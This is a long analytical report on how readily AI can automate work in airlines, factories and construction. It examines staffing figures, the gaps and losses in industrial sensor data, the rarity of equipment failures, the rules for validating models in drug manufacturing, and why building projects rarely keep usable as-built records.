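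Dividing jobs into desk work and physical work can mislead about which are easy to automate. Pilots do a physical job, but the autopilot already flies most of a typical route, and instruments record the aircraft's movements throughout. The aircraft can carry out decisions for much of the flight without a new kind of robot. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit because the law requires it, and because passengers and regulators want someone there who can handle situations the designers didn't foresee.

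### How much is left to save?

Heavy software use may also reduce the benefit of AI. In an essay on the average enterprise, the Substack writer Metacritic Capital argues that an airline already automated by ordinary software may have little left for AI to save, and that staff remain at the gates more because of rules and brand than because of a lack of technology.

The staffing figures give this argument a good deal of support. Ticket agents and customer service representatives hold about 19 percent of jobs at scheduled airlines but earn only about 10 percent of the wages. If AI did all their work, airlines would save at most a tenth of their payroll, before paying for the AI, and fuel and aircraft are also large costs. The bigger groups, pilots and flight attendants, are harder to cut because US rules require two pilots and roughly one flight attendant for every 50 seats, regardless of the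 software available.

Alaska Airlines uses Vector, a product from the software company Volantio, whose agents find overbooked flights and offer passengers compensation for switching before they reach the airport. Airline staff can tell it to leave out people with connections, or to watch for summer flights from Denver, where hot, thin air limits how much weight an aircraft can lift. Volantio's chief executive told PhocusWire that the company's earlier system could do such tasks too, but that they took Volantio and its client ten times longer. Even if this vendor's estimate is accurate, Vector has made an existing process quicker for a small number of analysts rather than automating something that people used to do by hand at every gate.

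Employment figures show no large saving in labour so far. Air transportation had 75,270 reservation and ticket agents in May 2022 and 76,100 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Air Transportation*. The number of airline pilots rose by 18 percent over the same period, so the number of agents per pilot fell, which could reflect self-service apps or a shortage of pilots in 2022 after the pandemic. Output per hour worked fell by 5.5 percent in 2025. The fall is weak evidence about AI, because airlines hire and schedule ahead of demand, but output per hour would be expected to rise if AI were already saving a lot of labour.

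The argument is weak because it measures savings mainly in staff. Southwest lost a great deal of money and goodwill in its breakdown, even though it was not overstaffed. Its later improvement also suggests that "already automated" overstates how good airline software was, since in 2022 the software still had enough wrong with it to make $112.4 million of new systems worth buying. If coding agents make such replacements cheaper, airlines could gain from AI without cutting gate staff.

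Work can be easy to automate even when the gain is small. An airline may find it easy to hand refunds to an AI agent but save little. A reliable robot bricklayer would save a builder a lot but is much harder to make. The original claim is about how readily AI can take over the work, but a company deciding what to buy also considers the saving. This might help explain the low rate of AI use in retail, where ordinary software may already have achieved most of the savings.

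### What airlines use AI for

The use of AI also differs dramatically from one part of an airline to another, according to *How Soon Will AI Revolutionize Our Industry?* by Macaulay (2026), chief information and data officer of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. Airlines are training systems to plan routes, forecast demand, raise revenue and decide when parts need maintenance. AI does 20 to 40 percent of airlines' coding.

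Airlines' use of AI is further along in customer service than in most operations. Southwest's upgraded chatbot finds specific answers in the airline's policy documents instead of returning generic text and links. But PhocusWire describes most airlines' current use of agents as cautious. Justin Bundick, Southwest's vice president for AI, compares working with an agent to working with a young employee who needs guidance and context, and says staff have to learn how to provide both.

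Macaulay's account of safety fits the claim about software and records least well. Airlines collect vast amounts of safety data, and AI can search it, classify written reports and look for patterns. Yet Macaulay thinks the spread of AI in safety work depends less on the technology's maturity than on whether organisations can adapt to it. The rarity of serious accidents probably adds to the difficulty, as rarity did with the pump. An airline may have records of millions of uneventful flights and hardly any serious accidents, so it can't easily show that a new system would have done better than the present one.

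Airlines also have less to spend on expensive AI because, as Macaulay points out, their profit margins are thinner than those of many other large industries. And they need to agree with airports, air traffic control and ground handlers on how to share data without exposing commercial secrets. None of these obstacles comes from unwritten expertise or a lack of robots, so even a business with good records can adopt AI slowly.

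Macaulay expects AI to take over some back-office roles but does not expect massive job cuts, because passenger numbers should double by 2050 and people will still want "the smile of the purser at the gangway". A trade body has reason to reassure its members' employees, but the prediction is consistent with the staffing figures, which show that most of the workforce is outside the back office.

### Which airline work fits the claim

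Rebooking, refunds, routine questions and pricing are well suited to automation. So is finding replacement aircraft and crews after a disruption, provided records of where people and planes are stay up to date. For all of these tasks, an airline has many past cases, quick feedback and software that can carry out the decision. Unusual cases will still need someone with authority to bend a rule, but they are a small part of the volume.

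Compliance suits automation only to the extent that it can be checked from documents. Macaulay imagines AI agents for a shipper, a freight forwarder and a cargo airline arranging a shipment between them and checking it against IATA's thousands of dangerous goods rules. Such agents could catch a missing declaration or a wrong label code far more reliably than a tired clerk, but they could not tell from the documents that somebody had packed a damaged lithium battery.

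Baggage and cargo handling resemble factory and building work. The airline knows from a barcode where a suitcase should go, but a person usually has to lift it into the hold. Better records would reduce the number of lost bags but wouldn't automate the lifting.

Records and sensor data capture only part of aircraft maintenance. Mechanics must document and sign for their work, which produces a lot of paperwork, and engine sensor readings can help a model forecast which part will fail. But a mechanic still has to open the panel and visually inspect what is behind it. This takes skill, and the log records little more of that skill than the work order for the pump did.

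## What stands between a factory's process data and a working AI system?

A factory with 1,000 sensors that each report once a second collects more than 86 million readings a day. But most process data (the readings and logs that machines produce while they run) lacks the information a model would need to interpret it, such as what the factory was making at the time or whether the machine was about to break. Failures are also rare, which makes it hard to train models for predictive maintenance (timing repairs by forecasting when equipment will fail). Process control, in which software adjusts a machine while it runs, offers many more examples to learn from, but the company first has to show that letting a model change the settings is safe.

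### The path of one reading

Suppose a food company fits a vibration sensor to a pump that moves tomato sauce, and one of the pump's bearings starts to wear. The sensor measures vibration 20,000 times a second, fast enough to pick up the small knock a damaged bearing makes as it turns. The sensor feeds a controller, an industrial computer that starts and stops the pump and holds its speed. The controller needs only the overall strength of the vibration, perhaps ten times a second, so it receives one number in place of every 2,000 measurements. That number rises when the pump shakes harder, but it omits the pattern that would distinguish a worn bearing from a loose mounting.

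The supervisory system, which shows operators the state of the whole line and sounds alarms, stores each sensor reading under a tag such as "P104_VT2". The engineer who chose the tag meant the second vibration sensor on pump 104. Someone else may have used a different naming scheme for the sensors on the next line. The tag also doesn't include the unit of measurement or show that a mechanic moved the sensor to the other end of the pump in March.

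The readings then go to the historian, a database that stores them over time and discards many of them to save space. A common method stores a new point only when the signal strays from a straight line by more than a set tolerance. Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025) tested this on artificial signals in *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*. Compression kept 32 of 1,000 temperature readings, with little information lost because temperature changes slowly, and 331 of 1,000 vibration readings. When the tolerance was too loose, analysis of the compressed data missed 35 percent of brief anomalies. Some forecasting models made smaller errors on the compressed temperature data, but a smoother signal is easier to predict, and the roughness that compression removed may contain the first sign of a fault.

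A separate production-management system tracks orders and batches, so it records what was in the pump. Thick sauce makes the pump work harder than thin sauce, so the same vibration could be normal with thick sauce and a warning sign with thin sauce. To tell the difference, an analyst has to match the historian's times with the batch times, and the match will be wrong if the systems' clocks differ or an operator entered the batch an hour late.

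An operator might slow a pump because it sounds rough. The process historian stores the lower speed but not the reason, so the data looks the same as if the operator had slowed the pump because the next tank was full. When a mechanic later replaces the bearing, the business system, which handles purchases, costs and work orders, records the repair. A fault predictor needs to learn from repairs like this one, but the record doesn't show when the damage began, and it may identify the pump by an asset number that doesn't appear in the historian.

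Each of these systems does its own job without data from the others. A controller can hold a speed without any record of the recipe, and an accountant can price a bearing without the vibration readings. A model has to be trained on all of this data together, so the 91 percent of US plants that held some information digitally in 2021 could still have been far from having a usable training set.

### Old machines and closed formats

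Many machines have no sensors. *AI in manufacturing*, by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, draws on interviews with European companies and business associations between December 2024 and April 2025. It found that older machines often cannot take sensors or communicate with other equipment, and that retrofitting them is expensive. Whether retrofitting is worthwhile depends on the machine. A textile company may find that sensors for its spinning equipment cost more than they save, because it can repair or replace the equipment when it breaks.

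Fitting the sensor doesn't guarantee good data either. Heat and vibration can upset its calibration, and dust or reflections spoil camera images. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, add that licensing restrictions can limit which sensors a factory may attach to a machine. The factory can place cameras and remote sensors nearby instead, but humidity, temperature and lighting interfere with them.

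Machines that do produce data often use incompatible formats, and two machines may report the same quantity in different units. An open standard called OPC UA gives machines a common way to describe and exchange data, but the companies that spoke to the OECD still struggle with mismatched interfaces. The factory and its equipment vendor may also both claim to own the data. Many smaller manufacturers keep records on paper or in old spreadsheets.

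Incompatible formats are probably the easiest of these problems to solve. Once a programmer works out how to convert a machine's data, the same conversion works for every reading the machine has stored. But nobody can recover vibration detail that the historian discarded, or an operator's reason for slowing a pump two years ago.

### Labels and the forty pumps

To learn to recognise a fault, a model usually needs examples labelled with what each one turned out to be. Labelling photographs of defective products is slow and expensive because a technician may have to sort thousands of them, but the technician can see the defect in the picture. Few people could tell from last year's vibration trace which part was failing, so the label has to come from whoever opened the machine.

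Even with perfect labels, there may be too few failures to learn from. Suppose the sauce company has 40 identical pumps, and each fails once every five years on average. That gives eight failures a year, or about two of each type if there are four equally common types. Assuming the failures are independent, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one type won't occur in a given year.

Those two examples have to serve for both training and testing. If the company uses both for testing, a predictor that catches only half of such failures would still catch both one time in four, and would look perfect. The company would have to wait 50 years to collect 100 examples of each type. It also has good reason to replace bearings before they fail, which makes the shortage worse because it never records what those failures would have looked like.

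False alarms are also a problem. A model that checks each of the 40 pumps daily makes 14,600 checks a year. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of healthy days, it would raise about 146 false alarms, against eight real failures. Mechanics who open 18 healthy pumps for every faulty one will soon stop responding to the alarms.

Researchers can easily overlook how few failures their data covers, because one failing bearing yields thousands of short recordings of the same failure. Published fault-diagnosis models often score above 99 percent, but *FreqCondNorm* (Raounak, L'Herminé and Zeng, 2026) points to earlier work showing that many widely cited results used clips from the same bearing in both the training and the test data. A model can then score well by recognising the bearing rather than the fault.

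One way around the shortage of failure recordings is to train a model only on recordings of healthy machines, which the company has in almost unlimited supply, and have it flag anything unusual. But the model can't identify which part is failing, and it may flag a new recipe as readily as a worn bearing.

### Borrowing failures from elsewhere

If 25 similar plants pooled their records, they would collect 100 examples of each type of failure in two years, but the examples would come from pumps that move different liquids, at different speeds, on different foundations. Lee and colleagues note that even machines of the same type and in the same condition often produce inconsistent data. The OECD also found that AI systems rarely transfer between factories without heavy customisation. Federated learning, in which each plant trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes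 to the model, could let companies pool what they learn without handing over their records, but the differences between their pumps would remain.

Simulation can produce any number of examples of equipment failure without damaging real equipment. But it can only include faults that engineers have thought of and understand well enough to model, and experts still have to check that the simulated readings resemble real ones. Simulation seems better suited to production planning, where the rules are known. Phantasma Labs, a German company, trains its planning software on millions of synthetic scenarios instead of a long history of data from each factory.

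A newer approach is to pretrain a time-series model on readings from many sources. Developers hope the model will learn patterns that also apply to machines outside its training data, much as language models learn patterns that apply to new text. Some of the people the OECD interviewed expect pretrained models to let companies buy industrial AI as a product rather than commission it as a project.

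Tests so far give only partial support for this. Raounak and colleagues used five public datasets covering bearings, gearboxes and aircraft engines. In each test, they pretrained their model on four datasets and tested it on the fifth. It correctly identified 82.1 percent of faults in one set of bearing recordings, 24.7 percent in another, and 9.9 percent in gearboxes. The researchers conclude that their model transfers within a family of equipment but not beyond it. The 24.7 percent result casts doubt on even that, because those recordings also came from bearings.

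Pretraining didn't help predict how long a part would last, which is what a maintenance planner most wants to know. On bearings run to failure, the pretrained model's average error was about twice that of a small network trained from scratch. The researchers think this is because part of the training had the model fill gaps in short stretches of signal, which teaches it the shape of a vibration but not how the vibration changes over a bearing's life.

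In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) tested a task similar to that of the mechanic who can hear a bad pump. They trained a conventional statistical method only on the sounds of normal pumps, recorded in factory noise. Given one faulty and one normal recording, the method rated the faulty one as more abnormal 69 percent of the time. MOMENT, a pretrained model, did so 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On simulated aircraft engines, a small network scored 96 percent and MOMENT scored 73 percent, although MOMENT's file was about 10,000 times larger.

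The comparison put the pretrained models at a disadvantage, because Wen and Chen used small versions and did not adapt them to the target machines. Larger or adapted models might well do better. But a company that wants to monitor its pumps now should probably start with a small model fitted to the pumps' normal behaviour, and even that may miss a lot that a good mechanic would hear.

Another approach uses maintenance records in place of examples of faults. *S2S-FDD* (2026) describes a system that turns sensor signals into sentences about trends, cycles and deviations, then uses past maintenance records to diagnose faults. Work orders that contain only "bearing replaced" would be of little use to it.

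### When the process changes

A model can also become less accurate after installation because the factory has changed, which engineers call drift. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries, covers drift among other risks.

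A cutting tool wears a little with every part, so the machine gradually draws more power. If developers trained a monitoring model in the week after a tool change, it may flag ordinary wear as a fault. They could retrain it every night on the latest readings, but it might then classify a dangerously worn tool as normal. A new product or a different grade of steel could also suddenly make the model inaccurate.

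Tool wear is worth predicting because, according to Lee and colleagues, it causes around 20 percent of unplanned downtime on production lines, and factories typically use only 50 to 80 percent of a tool's life before replacing it. But to separate wear from other changes, a model needs a record of when someone changed the tool and what the machine was cutting, and that information often sits in another system.

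### Getting the answer back to the machine

Factories usually separate the network that runs their machines from the one that runs their offices, so that someone who breaks into the email system can't stop a furnace. This separation also keeps many AI systems away from the equipment. CISA reports that predictive models typically run close to the machines and language models on the business side, possibly on data exported from the control network. A language model there could explain an alarm to a manager but couldn't act on it directly. Collecting all the plant's data in one place for analysis could also help an attacker plan more precise damage.

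Some newer controllers can run a small pretrained model, so the data doesn't have to be sent to the office network. The company then has to decide whether the model may change a setting or only raise an alarm. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, partly because they can invent plausible but false information.

Drug manufacturing shows how demanding the proof can be. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the European Union's manufacturing rules for medicines that went to consultation in 2025, covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The model must stay frozen after testing and always give the same output for the same input, which rules out language models for these uses. Developers must test it on data not used in training, with reliably checked labels, and any later change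 to the process requires a decision on whether to test again. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, which a factory might struggle to show if it has never measured how well its people do the job.

Such proof takes a long time when failures are rare. Suppose the sauce company had to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its predictor catches at least 95 percent of bearing failures. Even if the predictor never missed one, the company would need 59 failures to test it on. At two failures a year, that would take about 30 years.

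The ban on language models may not last. GMP Publishing's news item *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the ban after the technology received support during the consultation, and that the agency scheduled an expert workshop for summer 2026.

Companies can make safety easier to prove by limiting what the model can do. A robot at Comau, an automation company, pierced a package after its AI misinterpreted the object. Comau then added a conventional program that checks the AI's output before the robot moves. The company now has to prove that a fixed set of rules is safe, which is much easier than proving that a neural network will never make a mistake.

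### Why pharmaceuticals lead and textiles trail

Despite these strict rules, pharmaceutical companies use AI more than any other group of manufacturers that the OECD highlights. The figures below come from an official survey of EU businesses with at least ten employees in 2024. Across all manufacturing, 11 percent of businesses in the survey used AI.

| Industry | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|
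| Pharmaceuticals | 26% |
| Electronics | 25% |
| Basic metals | 9% |
| Food processing | 7% |
| Textiles and clothing | 6% |

The OECD suggests that the trailing industries have older equipment that doesn't work with AI, are less digitised and have more settled ways of working. The cost of a breakdown matters too. A chip factory can justify a lot of monitoring to protect a lithography machine, which is expensive, delicate and used to print circuits onto silicon. Drug makers have to document every batch, which probably makes it easier to match readings to products, though the OECD doesn't give this as a reason.

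These explanations are plausible, but the OECD does not test them against each other, and two of its findings fit them poorly. First, only 7.6 percent of pharmaceutical companies and 6 percent of electronics companies used AI in production. Most AI users in both industries must therefore use it only for other purposes, so better process data can't fully explain why these industries lead. Second, the basic metals industry trails even though steel mills run expensive machinery around the clock and the OECD names them as a good case for predictive maintenance. Firm size may explain some of this, since larger companies use AI more.

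Only 2.8 percent of manufacturing businesses used AI in production. Text mining was the most common AI technology, at 4.6 percent, ahead of image recognition at 2.7 percent. This matches the pattern in America, where firms use AI mostly for office work.

In the survey, 7.5 percent of manufacturers cited a lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI, 5 percent cited the availability or quality of data, and 4.8 percent cited incompatible equipment or software. The percentages for all the reasons the OECD lists add up to about a third, so most manufacturers named none of them. They may never have considered AI seriously enough to run into an obstacle.

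### Results from working factories

Some of the best evidence that AI can control a real production line comes from tyre making. *Intelligent Collaborative Optimization for Rubber Tyre Film Production* (2025) reports a test on a working line at MESNAC, which makes tyre machinery. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and being rewarded for good results. When they raised or lowered the target width of the rubber, the system reached the new width without significant overshoot.

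This task suits AI much better than predicting pump failures. The line measures the rubber continuously, and the measurements show almost immediately whether an adjustment worked. The test shows that the method works on real equipment, but not how much rubber the factory would save or whether the system would still work well after months of wear.

Larger gains come from systems that leave the decision to people. The OECD describes a 2022 study of semiconductor production in which a model ranked the process settings most responsible for quality losses. Engineers used the ranking to improve the process, and yield rose by 21 percent. The engineers' knowledge of the process surely accounts for some of that gain. The arrangement also avoided most of the safety problem, because the model never changed a setting.

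In a chapter of the roadmap by Lee and colleagues, World Economic Forum staff report improvements in production costs, cycle times and defect rates that often exceed 50 percent. These figures come from the Forum's network of showcase factories, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary factory can expect. The Forum's staff also write that many firms remain stuck in isolated pilots because of fragmented data, old systems, shortages of skilled workers, or plans that don't fit the business.

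AI agents are at an earlier stage in industry than these narrower models. *Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) cites a survey of agents in industrial automation that rated 75 percent of the systems at technology readiness levels 4 to 6. On that nine-point scale, these levels range from a laboratory test to a demonstration in realistic conditions. Only 9.1 percent of the systems came with evidence oriented towards deployment.

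An electricity transmission company described in the OECD's interviews used generative AI to make its photos, manuals and reports searchable, so that field engineers could find information by voice or text. The team maintaining the network shrank from 60 people to 35, and the company moved the others to different jobs. This was one of the clearest effects on staffing in the interviews, and it had little to do with sensor readings. The account came from another company, however, and doesn't show whether the smaller team maintained the network equally well.

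## Why is so little of a building project recorded in usable form?

A building project produces thousands of drawings, photos, emails and invoices, but few records that connect what the designers drew with what the crews built, or explain why the two differ. The firms have little reason to create those records, because each is paid for its own part of the job and then moves on to other sites and partners.

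A factory can keep collecting data from the same equipment. The sauce company in the earlier example saw too few pump failures to train a good predictor, but its 40 pumps stayed in place, so better sensors and tidier labels would remain useful. A contractor who makes the same effort on a building site has to start again on the next one, where the ground, design and subcontractors are different. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026), in *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, a survey report from the surveyors' professional body RICS, write that construction data "resets at each project boundary".

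How much this matters depends on what a model has to learn. If a contractor completes six schools a year, a program that recognises doors on drawings could learn from thousands of doors, but one that forecasts the size of a school's budget overrun would get only six results a year. Ground conditions, the designer or the price of steel could explain any of those results.

### What a building information model contains

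A building information model (BIM) is a digital model of a building that records data such as the material, size and position of each part. Software can use this data to list every fire door or to check for conflicts, such as a duct passing through a beam. The industry calls this check clash detection.

The architect, the structural engineer and the mechanical engineer usually each build their own model, and someone then combines them. An open format called Industry Foundation Classes (IFC) lets different programs exchange the models, but it doesn't require firms to describe things the same way. One architect may label a wall by its fire rating and another by its paint.

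A building information model (BIM) normally shows the finished design. It may leave out pipe hangers, small cables and scaffolding, and it rarely contains the hours a job took or the reasons for a decision. Contractors can link the model's parts to a schedule, but the schedule, like the model, shows what was planned rather than what happened.

Late in the design, the designers turn the model back into flat drawings. Foundamental's *Why software didn't "eat" AEC* (2026) puts this stage at roughly 40 percent of the design fee for architecture, engineering and construction (AEC) projects. Foundamental, which invests in construction technology and so has an interest in the problem, explains that drawings are needed because local authorities approve them and contracts refer to them. The contractor then counts the doors and measures the plasterboard again, partly to catch mistakes.

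### A pipe meets a beam

Suppose the model of a new office shows a chilled-water pipe running just below a steel beam. Clash detection found no problem because nobody had modelled the fire-protection boards around the beam. Once the boards are up, the fitter finds that the pipe won't fit where the model shows it.

The foreman can send the designers a request for information, the standard way to query a drawing. An engineer then approves a new route and issues a revised drawing. McKinsey's *How AI is reshaping the future of the AEC industry* describes a similar case, in which the crew waits or works around the problem during days of requests, drawing reviews and cost checks. Alternatively, the fitter can add two bends, run the rest of the pipe 15 cm lower and finish before lunch.

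If the fitter runs the pipe along the quick route, the only record may be a red line that the foreman draws on a paper print. At the end of the project, someone is supposed to copy such marks onto the as-built drawings, which are meant to show the building as it is. By then the ceiling hides the pipe, the print may be in the back of a van, and the fitter is working on another site.

The design model and the issued drawing both show a straight pipe, but the real pipe has two bends. An AI system that checked one document against the other would find no error. If a maintenance worker asked it where to drill, it could recommend a spot just below the pipe shown on the drawing, where the real pipe runs. An estimating model would learn that a straight pipe took several hours longer than usual, and might add those hours to the price of straight pipes on the next job.

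### When a scan disagrees with the model

Software that compares measurements of a building with its design can misread an ordinary site change. Bosché, Guillemet and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking the built status of MEP works* (mechanical, electrical and plumbing works), compared laser scans of a university utility corridor with the corridor's BIM. Their program matched a scanned point to a part of the model only if the point lay within 3 cm of where the part's surface should be.

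Under that rule, the program would count the fitter's pipe as missing and group the points from the real pipe with those from tools, temporary structures and passers-by. Similar methods had worked for walls and columns, but changes crews made on site caused serious problems in the corridor. A looser tolerance would catch more of the moved pipes, but it would also match some of them to their neighbours where pipes run close together.

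A robot that navigates by the BIM has a related problem. *When to Trust the BIM* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose scan of a single room is 20 cm out of line with the model. The scan would be the same whether the builders put the room in the wrong place or the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong, so scanning the room again wouldn't help. Seeing a wall outside the door could show which is wrong.

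Their method gives no answer when it can't distinguish between the explanations. In simulated cases of this kind, it gave the wrong cause in 1 of 120 answers, compared with 38 of 120 for a method that also gave no answer when unsure but answered equally often. Even when the cause is clear, it only proposes a change to the BIM for a person to check, because a wrong correction would spoil the model for everyone who uses it later.

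### Who would pay to keep the model right?

Updating the model takes the subcontractor time and mostly benefits the building's owner, perhaps ten years later. Suppose the pipe-fitting firm makes a 3 percent profit on a £200,000 contract, or £6,000. Paying a technician £1,500 for a week of updates would use up a quarter of that profit. *The challenge of AI adoption in the built environment sector*, by Pinsent Masons, a law firm that held a roundtable with 40 industry leaders, lists low margins and the stops and starts between projects among the barriers to AI.

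Liability further discourages accurate records. The engineer who adds the new route to the model may become responsible for a change they were never asked to approve. The subcontractor may not want to document a departure from the contract drawings. Foundamental describes the boundaries between firms as legal firewalls that limit each firm's responsibility to its own part. *A Multi-Server Information-Sharing Environment for Cross-Party Collaboration on A Private Cloud* (2024) lists responsibility, liability and ownership of the model among the main problems when organisations exchange building data.

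The owner could solve much of this by paying for an accurate as-built model and having someone check it before the ceilings are closed up. But the owner has to know at the start what information will be useful later, which is hard for the many owners who build only occasionally.

Ownership also keeps good data away from people who could train AI models on it. *Industrial3D* (2026) presents labelled scans of water-treatment facilities, and its team had design models for at least three of the rooms. The team planned to publish the scans but not the design models, which belong to the facility and its design contractor. An AI model would need matching pairs of designs and scans to learn how crews depart from drawings.

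Photographs are easier to share. *Assessing the AI Readiness of Construction Datasets* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 51 public collections of construction images and other visual data from 2005 to 2024. One has 10,000 images of ten types of machine, and another has about 20,000 pictures of workers, materials and equipment. A model can learn from these to recognise an excavator, but not to tell whether the excavator is digging in the right place, because that depends on the site plans.

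Contractors also have their own archives, but McKinsey considers most of them unusable because the files are inconsistent, on paper or scattered across systems. It adds that project files tend to record what people decided but not why. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it benefits if they worry about their data, but the pipe shows how easily the reason for a decision can go unrecorded. Even a perfectly updated drawing would show two bends with no reference to the fire-protection boards, so the next design team could make the same mistake.

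### Spreadsheets, paper and eleven systems

Most recent surveys of construction's digital tools come from companies that sell such tools. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) reports on one by Bluebeam, which sells software for marking up drawings. Autodesk, which sells design software, had Deloitte carry out the survey used in its *State of Digital Adoption in the Construction Industry 2025* (2025). Two Autodesk employees describe a larger Autodesk survey in an article for World Construction Network, a trade publication.

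| Reported by | Who answered | Tools in use |
|---|---|---|
| ASCE | 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals worldwide | 52% use paper during design and 49% during planning; 43% rely on physical signatures and approvals; 27% use AI |
| Autodesk | 894 construction businesses in Australia, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Malaysia and Singapore | 49% use construction management software, 45% BIM and 37% AI or machine learning |
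| World Construction Network | 3,503 construction leaders and experts in 27 countries | Spreadsheets are the top digital tool |

Businesses that answer a software company's survey probably use more software than most, so the true share that works on paper may well be higher. In the Deloitte survey, Japanese businesses used an average of 2.7 of the 16 technologies listed, and Indian businesses used 8.6. That difference may reflect which firms replied in each country as much as how the two industries work.

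Owning the software doesn't guarantee usable records either. The typical business in the Deloitte survey kept its project data in 11 separate systems, about half of them for dealing with subcontractors or suppliers. In Autodesk's *Mid-Year Check-In* (2026), Ariel Castillo of the contractor Miller-Davis says that when a contractor introduces digital payment applications but its trade partners still email PDFs, staff go back to chasing files and scanning paper. Castillo also mentions spreadsheets that still depend on one person's memory because nobody else understands the formulas.

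Some figures in this literature are too vague to use. World Construction Network repeats a claim that 96 percent of data "gets lost" in design and construction, then says more modestly that much of it is never reused. A site photo that nobody opens again isn't lost, and most probably don't need to be reopened. None of these surveys measured how often a firm updates its model after a change on site, which would be much more informative.

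### What sites record now, and what AI does with it

Construction sites now record far more than a few red lines on a print. Fixed cameras and drones photograph the work, laser scanners measure it, and supervisors fill in checklists on their phones. Daily logs record the weather, the number of workers, deliveries and delays. A checklist might show that someone inspected the pipe on Tuesday. A scan would show the pipe's position, but only if it was made before the ceiling went up.

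The most direct use of these measurements is tracking progress. On a mid-rise building in Texas, *Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Cost Estimation and Probabilistic Schedule Control* (2025) combined weekly drone photographs with monthly laser scans. Software aligned them with the BIM, calculated the area, volume or length of the finished work, and compared it with the plan. Multiplying the finished quantities by their budgeted prices gives the "earned value" of the work, so a manager can see whether the project is behind schedule without relying on each subcontractor's estimate. For doors and windows, the team also checked subcontractors' logs and lists of unfinished items, because scans can misclassify them.

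AI agents can also build a new model from the measurements. A technician usually has to trace the scan by hand, and Wang and García de Soto (2026) note in *Agent2BIM* that this labour usually costs more than the scanning. They tested an agent on a research laboratory and on a garage ceiling full of pipes and ducts. Given five panoramic photos of the laboratory and the width of one door, the agent found 100 of the 103 components but placed only 9 within 20 cm of their true position. With a short scan from a phone that measures distance by laser, it placed 89 within 20 cm.

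The garage ceiling was harder. The agent found 11 to 43 percent of the components from photos or video alone, and 75 to 93 percent when it had measured distances. Giving it an existing model along with the images improved the results but could carry old errors into the new model. Even the 20 cm standard is loose for this kind of work. The fitter moved the pipe only 15 cm, so a model that still showed it in its original position could pass.

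Most published results for estimating and scheduling are companies' own accounts of time saved. The engineering company Bechtel told ASCE that an AI agent divides a design into packages of installation work in minutes or hours, a task that used to take people days or weeks. A person leads the process and planners adjust the result. An executive at the Pinsent Masons roundtable described an AI system that cut an unnamed task from three months to three hours. Neither account shows whether the plans were better or the projects finished sooner.

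Dodge Construction Network's *AI for Contractors* (2026), a survey of 235 US contractors, has a similar weakness. ForConstructionPros' *AI Is Transforming Construction* reports that 87 percent of the contractors expected AI to have a meaningful effect, and that early users rated automated proposals highly. The study's partner, CMiC, sells construction software. More importantly, contractors can rate a proposal highly even if they lose money on the job it wins.

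An estimating model would improve much faster if it could compare its predictions with the actual cost of the work. But a main contractor often knows what it paid the pipe-fitting firm without knowing how many hours the fitters worked. The fitting firm knows the hours but has good reason to withhold them, because the contractor will bargain with it over the next price. AI can therefore help a contractor count fittings and compare bids long before it can reliably predict labour hours.

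Searching documents requires much less information from the site. Bechtel uses a language model to answer questions about equipment manuals, and the construction company Skanska has an assistant that searches safety rules. Both tools work from text that has already been written and checked. Coordinating drawings is harder. *AEC-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents 196 tasks of this kind and found that they struggled to locate things on drawings, search a whole set exhaustively and connect information across documents. The tests date from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

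McKinsey imagines a supervisor photographing a pipe that doesn't fit and receiving several new routes within minutes, with costs and available materials. The system would compare the photo with the latest BIM, so a proposed route could run into something that another crew had moved without recording the change. The easiest improvement might be a sentence in the daily log, such as "lowered chilled-water pipe 15 cm, fire boards in the way". A language model could find that sentence years later and link it to the drawing. Somebody would still have to write it that day, but a foreman with a phone could do that more easily than fully update the BIM.

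### Is construction just slow to change?

Foundamental argues that the construction industry's reliance on paper is a sensible response to its circumstances. A new tool may save an engineer some time, but if it makes a mistake, the firm that relied on it may have to tear out concrete. This caution can look like a dislike of new technology, especially given the industry's slow productivity growth. According to McKinsey, productivity in construction rose by 10 percent between 2000 and 2022, compared with 90 percent in manufacturing.

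Each firm on a project may have good reasons to keep its data to itself, even if this slows the industry as a whole. Pinsent Masons calls the sector conservative, but points out that car and aircraft makers, which also face heavy regulation and safety concerns, adopted technology much faster after reorganising their businesses. This suggests that regulation and danger alone don't explain why so little of a building project is recorded in usable form.

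*AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (Loria, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group in which more than two thirds of North American respondents had invested at least $250,000 in AI over two years, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it. The respondents were probably large firms, since few small builders could spend that much, but the survey shows that reluctance to buy isn't the whole problem.

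The RICS survey lets us compare construction with commercial property, where one firm often holds records on the same buildings for years. In both sectors, 39 percent of respondents were in early trials of AI, but 29 percent in commercial property used it regularly in specific processes, compared with 19 percent in construction. Storey and colleagues think continuous data and recurring income help property firms turn trials into routine use. Property software also had AI features earlier, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from data. Yet property respondents complained about data quality more often than construction respondents did, which Storey and colleagues think is because bad data becomes a bigger problem once firms use AI widely.

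England provides a test of what happens when developers have a financial reason to keep good records. The Building Safety Regulator's *Gateway Three* describes rules introduced after the Grenfell Tower fire. Nobody may move into a new residential building above 18 metres or seven storeys until the regulator has approved it, and the developer must submit as-built drawings, evidence of how it managed design changes, and a digital safety record called the "golden thread". An empty tower costs its developer a lot of money, so these rules are a much stronger incentive than a request to keep the BIM in order.

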